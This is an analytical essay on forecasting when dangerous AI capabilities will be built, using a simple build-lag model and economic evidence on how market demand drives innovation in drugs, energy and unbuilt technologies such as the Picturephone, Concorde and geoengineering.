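# Forecasting Dangerous AI Capabilities from Commercial Demand

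## What it means for a capability to be possible, built, sold and used

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Some forecasts concern dangerous capabilities, which are things an AI system can do that could cause severe harm if someone misused them or if the system acted against its operators' wishes. Examples include breaking into computer networks and coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon. Governments and AI companies want early warning of these capabilities because safeguards take time to prepare. Most forecasters try to provide it by estimating when a capability will become technically possible. But building a capability costs money, so a dangerous one may not appear until someone thinks it is worth paying for, even if it was possible earlier.

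Whether a possible capability gets built, sold and used may well depend on the capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists many abilities for evaluators to look for, including cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets a higher bar, requiring either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Some of its six candidates have obvious customers. Political campaigns would pay for persuasion that wins more votes per dollar, software companies would pay to find flaws in their own products, and AI companies would like to automate their own research. But nobody openly tries to buy advice on releasing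 a pathogen. A forecast based only on what is possible would miss this difference in demand.

### Four dates

A capability becomes feasible when known methods and existing resources are enough to achieve it, whether or not anyone has done so. It is built when a system has it, even if that system exists only inside the company that trained it. It is sold when outsiders can buy access, and widely used when it has become an ordinary part of many people's work. The build lag is the time between a capability becoming feasible and someone building it.

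Published schemes mostly divide up the later part of this sequence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, separates the existence of a capability from its deployment in widely used products and from its measurable effects on society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Both schemes begin once something exists, so neither covers a capability that a laboratory could build but has not.

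*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of AI researchers, asked when each of 39 tasks would be feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. The instructions added, "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." This clearly defines the date a capability becomes possible, but it deliberately excludes everything that demand might explain.

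People can argue about a forecast without disagreeing if they are predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when a system will exist and the economist is predicting when it will have a major effect on labour.

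Careful wording does not fully solve the problem. The survey asked the same broad question in two ways. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap of about 70 years. One of their guesses is that some respondents still considered adoption when answering the second question. Sarma and colleagues seem to have done the same, since their summary describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording excludes.

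Some disagreement remains even when forecasters agree on which date they mean. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, two groups of forecasters compared their views. One expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research, and the world to change radically within a decade. The other expects gradual, year-on-year improvement, as with earlier technologies.

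The time between a capability being built and being used varies a good deal by industry. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and the training of doctors. The build lag, which is the time between a capability becoming possible and being built, is harder to observe because there is no product yet whose spread can be tracked.

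### Two kinds of forecast

To make a feasibility forecast, forecasters choose an indicator, estimate how fast it is changing, and calculate when it will cross a threshold (Costa, 2026, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*). The indicator usually comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it does in ordinary use.

The best-known indicator is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve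 relating its chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore does not measure how long the model itself can work, and it does not mean that the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

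Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast made by extending such a trend. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, so the trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours because recent growth looked faster. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, for a model released two and a half months after the previous leader, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

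Forecasts can also go wrong because of how capability is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats every doubling as an equal step will misjudge the pace. Forecasters also have less independent evidence than one might expect from the number of published charts. In the sample of public results that Costa audited, 73% of the quantitative observations came from METR's programme.

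*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolates a combined capability score to about 4.4 units by October 2028, but nobody knows what score a model would need to bring down a power grid. Karnofsky points out that easy tests work well only while models fail them. A model that cannot answer questions about biological weapons surely cannot coach someone through making one, but answering them correctly doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, so the data for a trend line will mostly come from easier ones.

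A forecaster working from demand starts by asking who would want the capability, what they now pay for the people or tools that do the job, and what sellers say they plan to release. If 250 companies would each spend $200,000 on a system that probes their networks for weaknesses as well as a good consultant does, the market would be $50 million, and the forecaster can ask whether anybody would build the system for that amount.

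Sarma and colleagues treat the more than $300 billion a year that large technology firms are putting into AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast. They also give reasons to discount it. The biggest spenders often make the boldest claims about AI, so the spending is hardly independent of the claims, and a firm may invest only because it fears falling behind a rival. Demand may also fall short of what the firms expect. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as its size predicted, which Bengio and colleagues take as a sign that technical gains do not always bring proportionate economic value.

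The two kinds of forecast reflect two older theories about invention. Technology push is the view that inventions arrive mainly when science and engineering make them possible, and demand pull is the view that they arrive mainly when enough people will pay for them. Chidamber and Kon (1994), in *A research retrospective of innovation inception and success*, examined eight key studies of the question and judged the research inconclusive. It may be a mistake to expect one theory to prove right, since Kline and Rosenberg, in a chapter on commercial innovation, wrote that a successful innovation has to overcome both technological and commercial obstacles. If that is right, it is more useful to ask which kind of obstacle delays a given capability longer.

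### A model of the build lag

A small model makes that question precise. Let C₀ be the cost of building a capability on the day it becomes feasible, and let V be the value that buyers and the developer together place on having it. Suppose the cost halves every h years. After t years it is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h).

A developer builds once the cost has fallen to the value, that is, when C(t) = V. Solving for t gives the build lag:

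build lag = h × log₂(C₀/V).

The logarithm is the number of times the cost must halve before the project is worth doing. If V is already at least C₀, no halving is needed and the developer builds at once.

If the network-probing system, with V = $50 million, would cost $1 billion to build on the day it becomes feasible, the cost has to fall by a factor of 20 to reach V. That takes about 4.3 halvings. If the cost halves every six months, the lag is about 2.2 years. If it halves every ten years, the lag is about 43 years.

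The first of these cases looks more like present-day AI. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and expected $1–10 billion for the next generation, so $1 billion is a reasonable cost for a capability that has only just become possible. They also cite estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, though the data are consistent with anything from two to six times. A threefold gain per year halves the cost about every 0.63 years, and the full range gives halving times from about 0.4 years to one year. Here is the lag for three values of V, with C₀ fixed at $1 billion.

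| Value V | Cost halves every 6 months | Cost falls threefold each year | Cost halves every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.8 years | 4.8 years | 76 years |
| $50 million | 2.2 years | 2.7 years | 43 years |
| $500 million | 0.5 years | 0.6 years | 10 years |

Within each column, doubling V shortens the lag by exactly h, which is six months in the first column and ten years in the last. A forecaster who misjudges the market by a factor of ten will be wrong by about 20 months if costs halve every six months, and by 33 years if they halve every ten years. Weak demand therefore causes a long delay only when costs fall slowly. When they fall fast, an error in the feasibility date can easily matter more than an error about demand, because it carries over to the build date in full.

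Some dangerous capabilities may not belong in the fast columns, because the efficiency estimates are for language models in general. A capability that depends on laboratory experiments or human trials could get cheaper much more slowly, since better algorithms do not speed up cell growth.

The model also assumes that V is constant, but markets grow. If V doubles every g years while the cost halves every h years, the lag becomes log₂(C₀/V) divided by (1/h + 1/g), where V is now the starting value. With V doubling every two years, the 2.2-year lag shrinks to about 1.7 years and the 43-year lag to about 7. Market growth shortens the lag most where costs are barely falling.

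Legal penalties are missing, but one can include them by subtracting the expected penalty from V. If the developer of the network-probing system expects to pay $40 million in damages when criminals misuse it, the net value is $10 million and the lag at the six-month halving rate rises from 2.2 years to 3.3. If the expected penalty exceeds V, no fall in cost makes the project worthwhile. A large enough penalty can therefore stop developers within the law's reach from building a capability that low demand would only delay.

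Uncertainty is missing as well. Developers do not know C or V beforehand, and their guesses differ. When several developers are competing, the most optimistic one builds first. If the typical developer values a capability at $50 million and one rival believes it is worth $400 million, the rival builds it three halvings earlier. Some buyers also do not appear in price data. Kline and Rosenberg left military innovation out of their chapter because its characteristics are so different, and an intelligence agency may value a hacking tool at far more than any commercial customer would pay.

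The formula assumes that someone must decide to pay for each capability specifically. For AI, its most important omission is that some skills come at no extra cost from training aimed at something else. For example, the hacking skill that the network-probing system needs can come with better coding. If it does, nobody has to find $1 billion or 250 customers for it, and the build lag is zero however small the market. Forecasting the capability then means forecasting when the coding model will arrive.

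## How strongly demand steers invention

The build-lag formula assumes that a capability arrives sooner if people will pay more for it. Economists have argued about this since the 1930s, and since about 2000 they have had good enough data to measure how strongly invention responds to money. Most of their measurements concern medicines and energy. The numbers don't transfer directly to AI, but they give a forecaster some idea of how much demand might speed up a capability.

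### Hicks, Schmookler and their critics

The British economist John Hicks suggested in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when something firms need becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If wages rise, for example, factory owners will pay more for machines that save labour. Economists call this induced innovation. In 1960 W. E. G. Salter pointed out that firms want to cut their total costs, and a dollar saved on coal is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages, so it isn't obvious why inventors should concentrate on whatever has become expensive. One possible answer is that firms gain most by economising on whatever they spend most on. A firm that spends $8 million on wages and $2 million on coal gains four times as much from a 10% saving on wages as from the same percentage saving on coal. But in that case inventors are responding to total spending, which can be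 large even when the price is low.

The American economist Jacob Schmookler made total spending central to the theory that demand steers invention. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), he compared patents on industrial equipment with investment in that equipment. Patents on railway equipment, for example, rose and fell with investment in railways, usually a little later, which suggested that the investment was attracting inventors. Acemoglu and Linn note in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) that Schmookler titled two chapters "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market."

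Many later studies of individual firms reached similar conclusions, but Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) rejected most of them in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. Some of the studies looked only at commercially successful innovations. These had all found buyers, so demand was bound to look important, and the studies excluded products that people would have bought but nobody knew how to make. The studies also left out basic research and defined demand so broadly that it could cover almost any human need.

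A need becomes demand only when somebody is able and willing to pay to meet it. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer, who argues that companies do too little research on malaria because the people who suffer from it have little money. People will also pay for things they don't need. Nintil's summary of the *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation* quotes a passage that calls the saying about necessity being the mother of invention "simultaneously a platitude and a falsehood". Nobody needed an iPod, for example, but millions of people would pay for one. A forecaster who considers only what people need will therefore expect too many inventions where people can't or won't pay, and too few where they will pay for things they don't need.

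Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that demand is necessary for innovation but not sufficient. That seems right, but it leaves open how much difference a larger market makes.

### Directed technical change

Hicks's and Schmookler's theories can give opposite predictions. If skilled workers become plentiful, their wages fall, and Hicks's theory predicts less effort to economise on them. Schmookler's predicts more inventions for them to use, because there are more users. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, combined the two ideas in one model and worked out which effect is stronger.

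Suppose that skilled and unskilled workers make different goods using different machines, and that inventors earn money by selling the machines. A machine is worth more to its users if the good it helps to make sells at a high price. This is the price effect. An inventor also sells more machines if more people can use them, which is the market-size effect. Multiplying the two gives the profit from inventing for skilled workers relative to the profit from inventing for unskilled workers:

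relative profit = (p_S/p_U)^(1/β) × (S/U).

Here p_S and p_U are the prices of the two goods, S and U are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and β is the share of each good's revenue that goes to the workers who make it.

If the number of skilled workers doubles, S/U doubles too, and this favours machines for them. But the economy now makes more of the skilled workers' good, so its price falls, and the first term shrinks. How far it falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can use one group's work in place of the other's. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in the relative wage of skilled workers leads employers to use about 2% fewer of them relative to unskilled workers. Working out the fall in price and putting it into the formula shows that, with existing technology held fixed, relative profit is proportional to

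(S/U)^((σ−1)/σ).

The larger market attracts more research when this exponent is positive, that is, when σ is greater than 1. With σ = 2, doubling the number of skilled workers raises the relative profit from inventing for them by 41%. With σ = 0.5, the same doubling lowers the price so much that the relative profit halves. With σ = 1, the effects of the larger market and the lower price cancel, so the relative profit doesn't change.

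Even when σ is below 1, the change in technology favours the group that grew. Inventors then work on machines for unskilled workers, but the two goods complement each other, so making more of one raises the value of the other. Acemoglu's lecture notes for MIT's *14.452 Economic Growth* describe the market-size effect as often the more powerful of the two effects. Still, the condition on σ implies that many potential users won't attract much research if serving them all would make the price collapse.

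### Two estimates from the drug industry

Economists measure how strongly demand affects invention with an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. If a 10% larger market leads to 5% more new drugs, the elasticity of innovation with respect to market size is 0.5. When market size changes a lot, small differences in elasticity have large effects. If the elasticity e stays constant, doubling the market multiplies the number of new drugs by 2^e. That means 17% more drugs if e is 0.23, twice as many if it is 1, and 16 times as many if it is 4.

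Because a good drug creates its own market, a simple comparison would find more new drugs in big markets even if companies paid no attention to money. To isolate the effect of market size on new drugs, Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American population, which has little to do with progress in pharmacology. They divided drugs into 33 categories and worked out how much people of each age spent on each category. Holding these age profiles fixed, they calculated how much each market would have grown or shrunk between 1970 and 2000 from changes in people's ages and incomes alone.

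As the baby boomers grew older, fewer new drugs appeared in the categories used mostly by young people, and more in those used mostly by the middle-aged. A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, not counting generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired). For new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold in the United States, the increase was 4–6%.

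Faster scientific progress on the diseases of middle age might have produced the same pattern. To check, Acemoglu and Linn controlled for federal research funding, the years of life lost to each group of diseases, and trends in drug approvals before 1970. They also left out the categories in which biotechnology firms were most active. Across these checks, the estimate for new molecular entities stayed between about 3.3 and 4.6. When they ran a more demanding test that gave each of 16 broad drug classes its own steady trend, the estimate rose to 7.6 with a standard error of 5.8, which is too imprecise to tell us much.

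Ten years later, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found an elasticity of only 0.23. They used sales data from 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 to estimate what each drug would earn over its lifetime. To isolate changes in market size that the drugs themselves had not caused, they used population, national income and the number of deaths from related diseases. By their estimate, it takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue, on average, to bring one more new drug to market.

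An elasticity below 1 means innovation grows more slowly than the market. Dubois and colleagues suggest that competition is partly responsible, since each additional drug for the same disease lowers the profit margins of the others. In the simplest version of their model, the number of drugs grows with the square root of potential demand, so a market has to quadruple to support twice as many drugs. Researchers may also have used up the easiest ideas.

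Most of the gap between the estimates of 4 and 0.23 exists because they measure different things. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025) makes them more comparable.

| | Acemoglu and Linn | Dubois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Potential US market, given people's ages and incomes | Expected lifetime revenue in 14 countries |
| Elasticity as published | About 4, or 4–6 for new molecular entities | 0.23 |
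| Elasticity with respect to actual US revenue | 1–1.5 | 0.23–0.58 |

The biggest correction converts Acemoglu and Linn's estimate from potential demand to actual sales. In their data, a 1% increase in the potential market went with an increase of about 4% in actual sales, so dividing by four lowers the estimate to between 1 and 1.5. The other estimate, 0.23, needs a correction for geography. The United States provides about 40% of the industry's revenue but a larger share of its profit, so a dollar of American sales probably encourages more research than a dollar of foreign sales. If foreign sales encouraged none, the American elasticity would be 0.23 divided by 0.4, or about 0.58.

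Weaknesses in the data may explain the rest of the gap. Dubois and colleagues observed only 11 years of sales, so they used averages to fill in sales for 9 to 19 years of each drug's 20-year life. Errors in that step could have pushed their estimate towards zero. Acemoglu and Linn left out biologic drugs, which became more important during the period they studied. Filson and colleagues judge that the long-run elasticity for US revenue typically lies between 0.25 and 1.5. The range is wide, but every study they consider credible finds that more revenue leads to more innovation.

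A single elasticity is also a simplification, because the response varies with the size of the price change and over time. In a simulation that Filson and colleagues describe, cutting drug prices by 10–25% gives a revenue elasticity of about 0.6, and cutting them by 40–50% gives about 1.4. Large cuts have a disproportionate effect because a drug's profit disappears well before its price reaches zero. In another model, the number of research programmes almost triples when every country abandons price controls, then settles at about 50% above its old level because companies foresee how crowded the market will become. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first few years of such a boom would greatly overestimate the number of later research programmes.

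### Which stages of research respond

Counting finished drugs doesn't show what the companies did differently. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, followed vaccines through the stages of development. Three American policies suddenly made it more profitable to develop vaccines against six diseases. In 1986 a compensation fund protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 federal health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination in full. Finkelstein compared vaccines against these six diseases with vaccines against diseases the policies did not affect.

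The policies led to about 2.5 times as many new clinical trials, which test vaccines in people. The increase began about a year after each policy. An extra dollar of expected annual revenue led to about six cents of extra annual investment. But Finkelstein found no increase in new animal trials or in patents. An earlier draft, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, describes clinical trials as the commercialisation of existing technology. Companies seem to have moved vaccine candidates they already had into clinical trials.

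Finkelstein could have missed a modest effect, because the data on animal trials were much poorer than the data on clinical trials and vaccine researchers patent relatively few of their discoveries. The study is also limited to improved versions of existing products, since all six diseases already had vaccines.

However, research on a later and larger policy points the same way. In 2006 Medicare began to pay for prescription drugs. Margaret Blume-Kohout and Neeraj Sood found that early clinical trials increased most for the kinds of drugs older people use. Filson and colleagues report that the number of drugs entering these trials was 26% above the earlier trend in 2004–2005, after Congress passed the law but before it took effect, and 51% above it by 2008–2010. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins found that the policy had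 no detectable effect over the following decade on biomedical research, the science from which new drugs eventually come.

China's national insurer offered to cover innovative drugs in return for large price cuts. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that the offer added 0.56 clinical trials per disease per year, so the larger number of paying patients evidently outweighed the lower price of each treatment.

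### Energy prices and patents

Demand can have a large effect on applied invention even if it has little effect on basic science. The oil crisis of 1973 gave economists a good chance to see how quickly invention responds. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to study 11 energy technologies, including solar power, fuel cells and the reuse of industrial waste heat. Popp measured each technology's share of all patent applications so that a general rise or fall in patenting would not distort the results.

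Inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Across the 11 technologies Popp studied, a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises a technology's share of patents by about 3.5% (a long-run elasticity of 0.354). Popp assumed that inventors base their expectations on past prices, and estimated that each year's price counts for 0.829 times as much as the next year's. With that weight, half of the full effect arrives in less than four years and about 90% within 13.

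Patenting in most of these fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003), a later review, attributes this early peak to diminishing returns. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, and as the boom went on, each new energy patent became less likely to be cited, which suggests that new patents were giving inventors less useful material to build on. In a 1999 draft of his study, Popp considers whether falling political support could explain the decline instead, but the decline began during the Carter administration, when government support for energy research was at its highest.

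This also shows why a study of demand has to measure supply. When Popp replaced the measure of existing knowledge with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce invention. Opportunities were shrinking fastest when prices were highest, so the effect of shrinking opportunities looked like an effect of prices.

Acemoglu and Linn describe a study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of air conditioners sold by Sears, an American retailer. Between 1960 and 1980 the typical model became much cheaper but hardly any more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990, after energy prices had risen, its cost barely changed and its efficiency improved a lot. According to *Fueling the innovative process*, a study of oil prices and car technology, manufacturers increasingly offered efficient units that had already been technologically feasible, so not all of these models required new discoveries. Newell,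 Jaffe and Stavins concluded that energy prices had changed the direction of innovation in many products but not its overall rate.

### Simultaneous discoveries and unmet demands

People who favour technology push often point out that different inventors keep making the same discovery at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 cases in 1961, and in 85 of them three or more people had made the discovery independently. The usual explanation is that several people make a discovery once the earlier ideas it depends on exist. On this view, someone was bound to build a steamboat once there were boats and steam engines.

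Simultaneous discovery doesn't rule out demand as a cause, though. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. They had the same scientific knowledge, but both had also been trying to invent a telegraph that could carry several messages at once, which telegraph companies badly wanted. Shared demand could have led them both to the telephone. Demand is a less plausible explanation for natural selection, which had no commercial market. The lists of simultaneous discoveries also have a weakness as evidence, because they leave out the discoveries that only one person made. If enough people work on similar problems, some will finish together by chance.

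Demands that stayed unmet for a long time are better evidence that money alone can't determine when an invention arrives. For centuries sailors couldn't reliably find their longitude at sea, and ships and cargoes were lost as a result. This was demand in the strict sense, since governments offered to pay for a solution. Philip III of Spain announced a reward in 1598, and the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 in 1714. John Harrison's marine timekeeper worked well on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, and by 1767 navigators also had published tables for working out longitude from the moon's position. After more than 150 years of rewards, two different solutions had become practical within a few years of each other. The British prize surely helped, since Harrison spent decades pursuing it. But the Spanish reward had not been enough when clocks and astronomical tables were much worse.

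The theoretical part of Acemoglu and Linn's paper has room for both influences. In their model, the number of new drugs of a given type per year is

n = δπ − r,

or zero if that would be negative. Here δ is the number of new drugs that a dollar of research produces on average, π is the annual profit from owning the best drug, and r is the interest rate. Suppose that it takes $1 billion of research to find a new drug, that the best drug earns $200 million a year, and that the interest rate is 5%. Then n is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, or about one new drug every seven years. If the profit halves, n falls to 0.05, or one drug every 20 years. Halving the productivity of research has exactly the same effect. If either falls to a quarter of its original value, companies stop doing the research altogether. A larger market can therefore make up for difficult science, but only if δ is above zero. Longitude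 in 1598 was probably close to a case where it was not.

### Direction and timing

Demand explains the direction of invention fairly well. The range of elasticities that Filson and colleagues give implies that a market ten times as large attracts between 1.8 and 32 times as much innovation. Even the low end would help a forecaster judge which of two equally difficult capabilities developers will work on harder. At the high end, the forecaster could almost ignore the smaller market.

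The same figures can help estimate timing once a product is within reach. If a small market would produce its first success after 20 years on average, a market ten times as large would produce one after about 11 years with an elasticity of 0.25, and after two years with an elasticity of 1. This assumes that more research brings success proportionately sooner, which is optimistic if companies duplicate one another's work. It also assumes that the problem is ready to be solved. Solar patents increased more than twentyfold within three years of 1972. This was a good sign that people had started trying but a poor guide to when they would succeed, since solar electricity did not become cheap enough to compete widely with fossil fuels until the 2010s.

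Demand most clearly affects timing late in development, when companies decide whether to test, finish and sell something they already know how to make. In the build-lag formula, demand mostly shortens the wait after a capability becomes feasible. The studies of vaccines and Medicare give little reason to think that a promising market makes a capability feasible much sooner.

That separation may be weaker in AI. Basic biomedical research takes place largely in universities and public institutes, which don't depend on drug sales, but leading AI companies do much of their own basic research. Filson and colleagues note that current profits, as well as expected future profits, can raise research spending, because a firm's own money is usually cheaper than money raised from investors. An AI company that earns a lot from one product can spend the money on making its models more capable in general,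 including at skills that none of its customers asked for.

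## Technologies that were possible but went unbuilt

Counts of patents and new drugs leave out inventions that nobody made. Studying how long weak demand or deliberate restraint can hold a technology back therefore requires examples of technologies that were possible but didn't appear, or that never left the laboratory. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has been collecting such examples. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers three it has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. The table adds four more.

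| Technology | Possible from | Who would have paid | Main obstacle | Built later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picturephone (video calls by telephone) | 1964 | Businesses, then households | Price, and few people to call | Yes, over the internet from the 2000s |
| Supersonic airliners | 1969 | Airlines | Running costs | Flew with state support; none since 2003 |
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the earth) | Proposed in 1974; feasibility disputed | Large countries | Opposition to experiments | No |
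| Covid challenge trials (infecting volunteers to test vaccines) | 2020 | Vaccine makers, governments | Ethical caution | Only after ordinary trials had succeeded |
| Human reproductive cloning | After 1996, but never shown to be safe | Some would-be parents | Bans and medical risk | No verified case |
| Nuclear power | 1950s | Electricity companies | Cost, partly from regulation | Yes, in some countries |
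| Face search (naming a stranger from a photo) | About 2011 | Police, companies, individuals | Google and Facebook held it back | Yes, by Clearview AI |

The obstacles overlap. American law restricted supersonic flight, for example, and demand for new power stations weakened just as regulation was making nuclear plants more expensive.

### Too few buyers at the price

AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone network, showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened public booths in three cities. A three-minute call between New York and Washington cost $16. In 1970 the company began renting sets to businesses in Pittsburgh for $160 a month (about $1,300 today) and expected a million sets to be in use by 1980. The service never had more than about 500 subscribers, and AT&T gave up on it during the 1970s.

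A picture call used about as much network capacity as a hundred ordinary calls, so AT&T could not cut the price very far. A Picturephone was also useful only for calling other people who had one, so it was a poor purchase for the first customers. Video calling became common after Skype began offering it free in 2006. By then many people had bought computers and broadband connections for other reasons, so a video call cost them almost nothing extra. People's desire to see the person they were calling had probably not grown much since the Picturephone.

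Supersonic airliners had wealthy customers, but not enough of them. Concorde, which Britain and France developed together, first flew in 1969 and entered service in 1976. More than a dozen airlines had held options to buy it, but Pan Am and TWA gave theirs up in 1973 and others followed. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the usual time, but it burned roughly as much fuel as a Boeing 747 with around four times as many seats. Oil prices then quadrupled. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out most American routes. Only Air France and British Airways bought the aircraft, and they had 14 in service between them.

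The British and French governments paid for Concorde's development. Boeing was working on a rival design with American government money, and abandoned it when Congress stopped the funding in 1971. Private investors would probably not have built Concorde either, so a forecaster who looked only at ticket sales would have missed it. Concorde retired in 2003 and no supersonic airliner has replaced it, although the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025. Video calls came back and supersonic travel has not, probably because sending video costs a tiny fraction of what it did in 1970, while flying an airliner at twice the speed of sound still takes a great deal of fuel.

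### Restraint despite large expected value

The best-known form of geoengineering would use aircraft to release fine particles into the stratosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight back into space. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, which is at least 100 times the cost.

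No single customer would receive all of that benefit, though. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain a net $10 billion or so a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the worldwide figure. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies make $10–25 billion a year in profit and could perhaps afford the project, but they would risk a public backlash and the loss of important markets.

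Scientists' reluctance seems to have held back geoengineering more than the lack of a customer did. Before 2006, researchers published only one or two papers on it a year. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo by arguing for more research, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Experiments are still rare. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so governments seldom fund it, and environmental groups campaign against individual tests. AI Impacts counts two attempts since 2010 to run outdoor experiments on stratospheric particles, neither of which went ahead. Governments will not use the method until someone has measured its risks, and measuring them properly requires outdoor experiments.

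A small start-up, Make Sunsets, has since ignored the taboo. In April 2022, it launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Baja California, Mexico, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but the company did not need anyone's scientific approval.

It's still unclear whether geoengineering on a useful scale is feasible. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner concluded in 2018 that no existing aircraft could carry enough material high enough, although a manufacturer could design one at an affordable cost. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman 2025) reports a warning from more than 40 experts that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work, but their study dealt mainly with proposals for the polar regions, so it doesn't settle whether geoengineering could work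 for the whole planet. A simpler explanation for the delay is that governments may see little reason yet to pay for a risky remedy. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* describes the effects of climate change on human societies so far as marginal, and governments may privately agree. That would explain why nobody has deployed geoengineering, but not why scientists so rarely study it outdoors.

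AI Impacts' second case, the human challenge trial, was more clearly feasible. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect a small number of volunteers with a disease, rather than recruiting tens of thousands of people and waiting months for a few to catch it, as they do in an ordinary vaccine trial. Freethink's *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?* reports that the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed this for Covid vaccines in 2020. But nobody ran a challenge trial of a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way.

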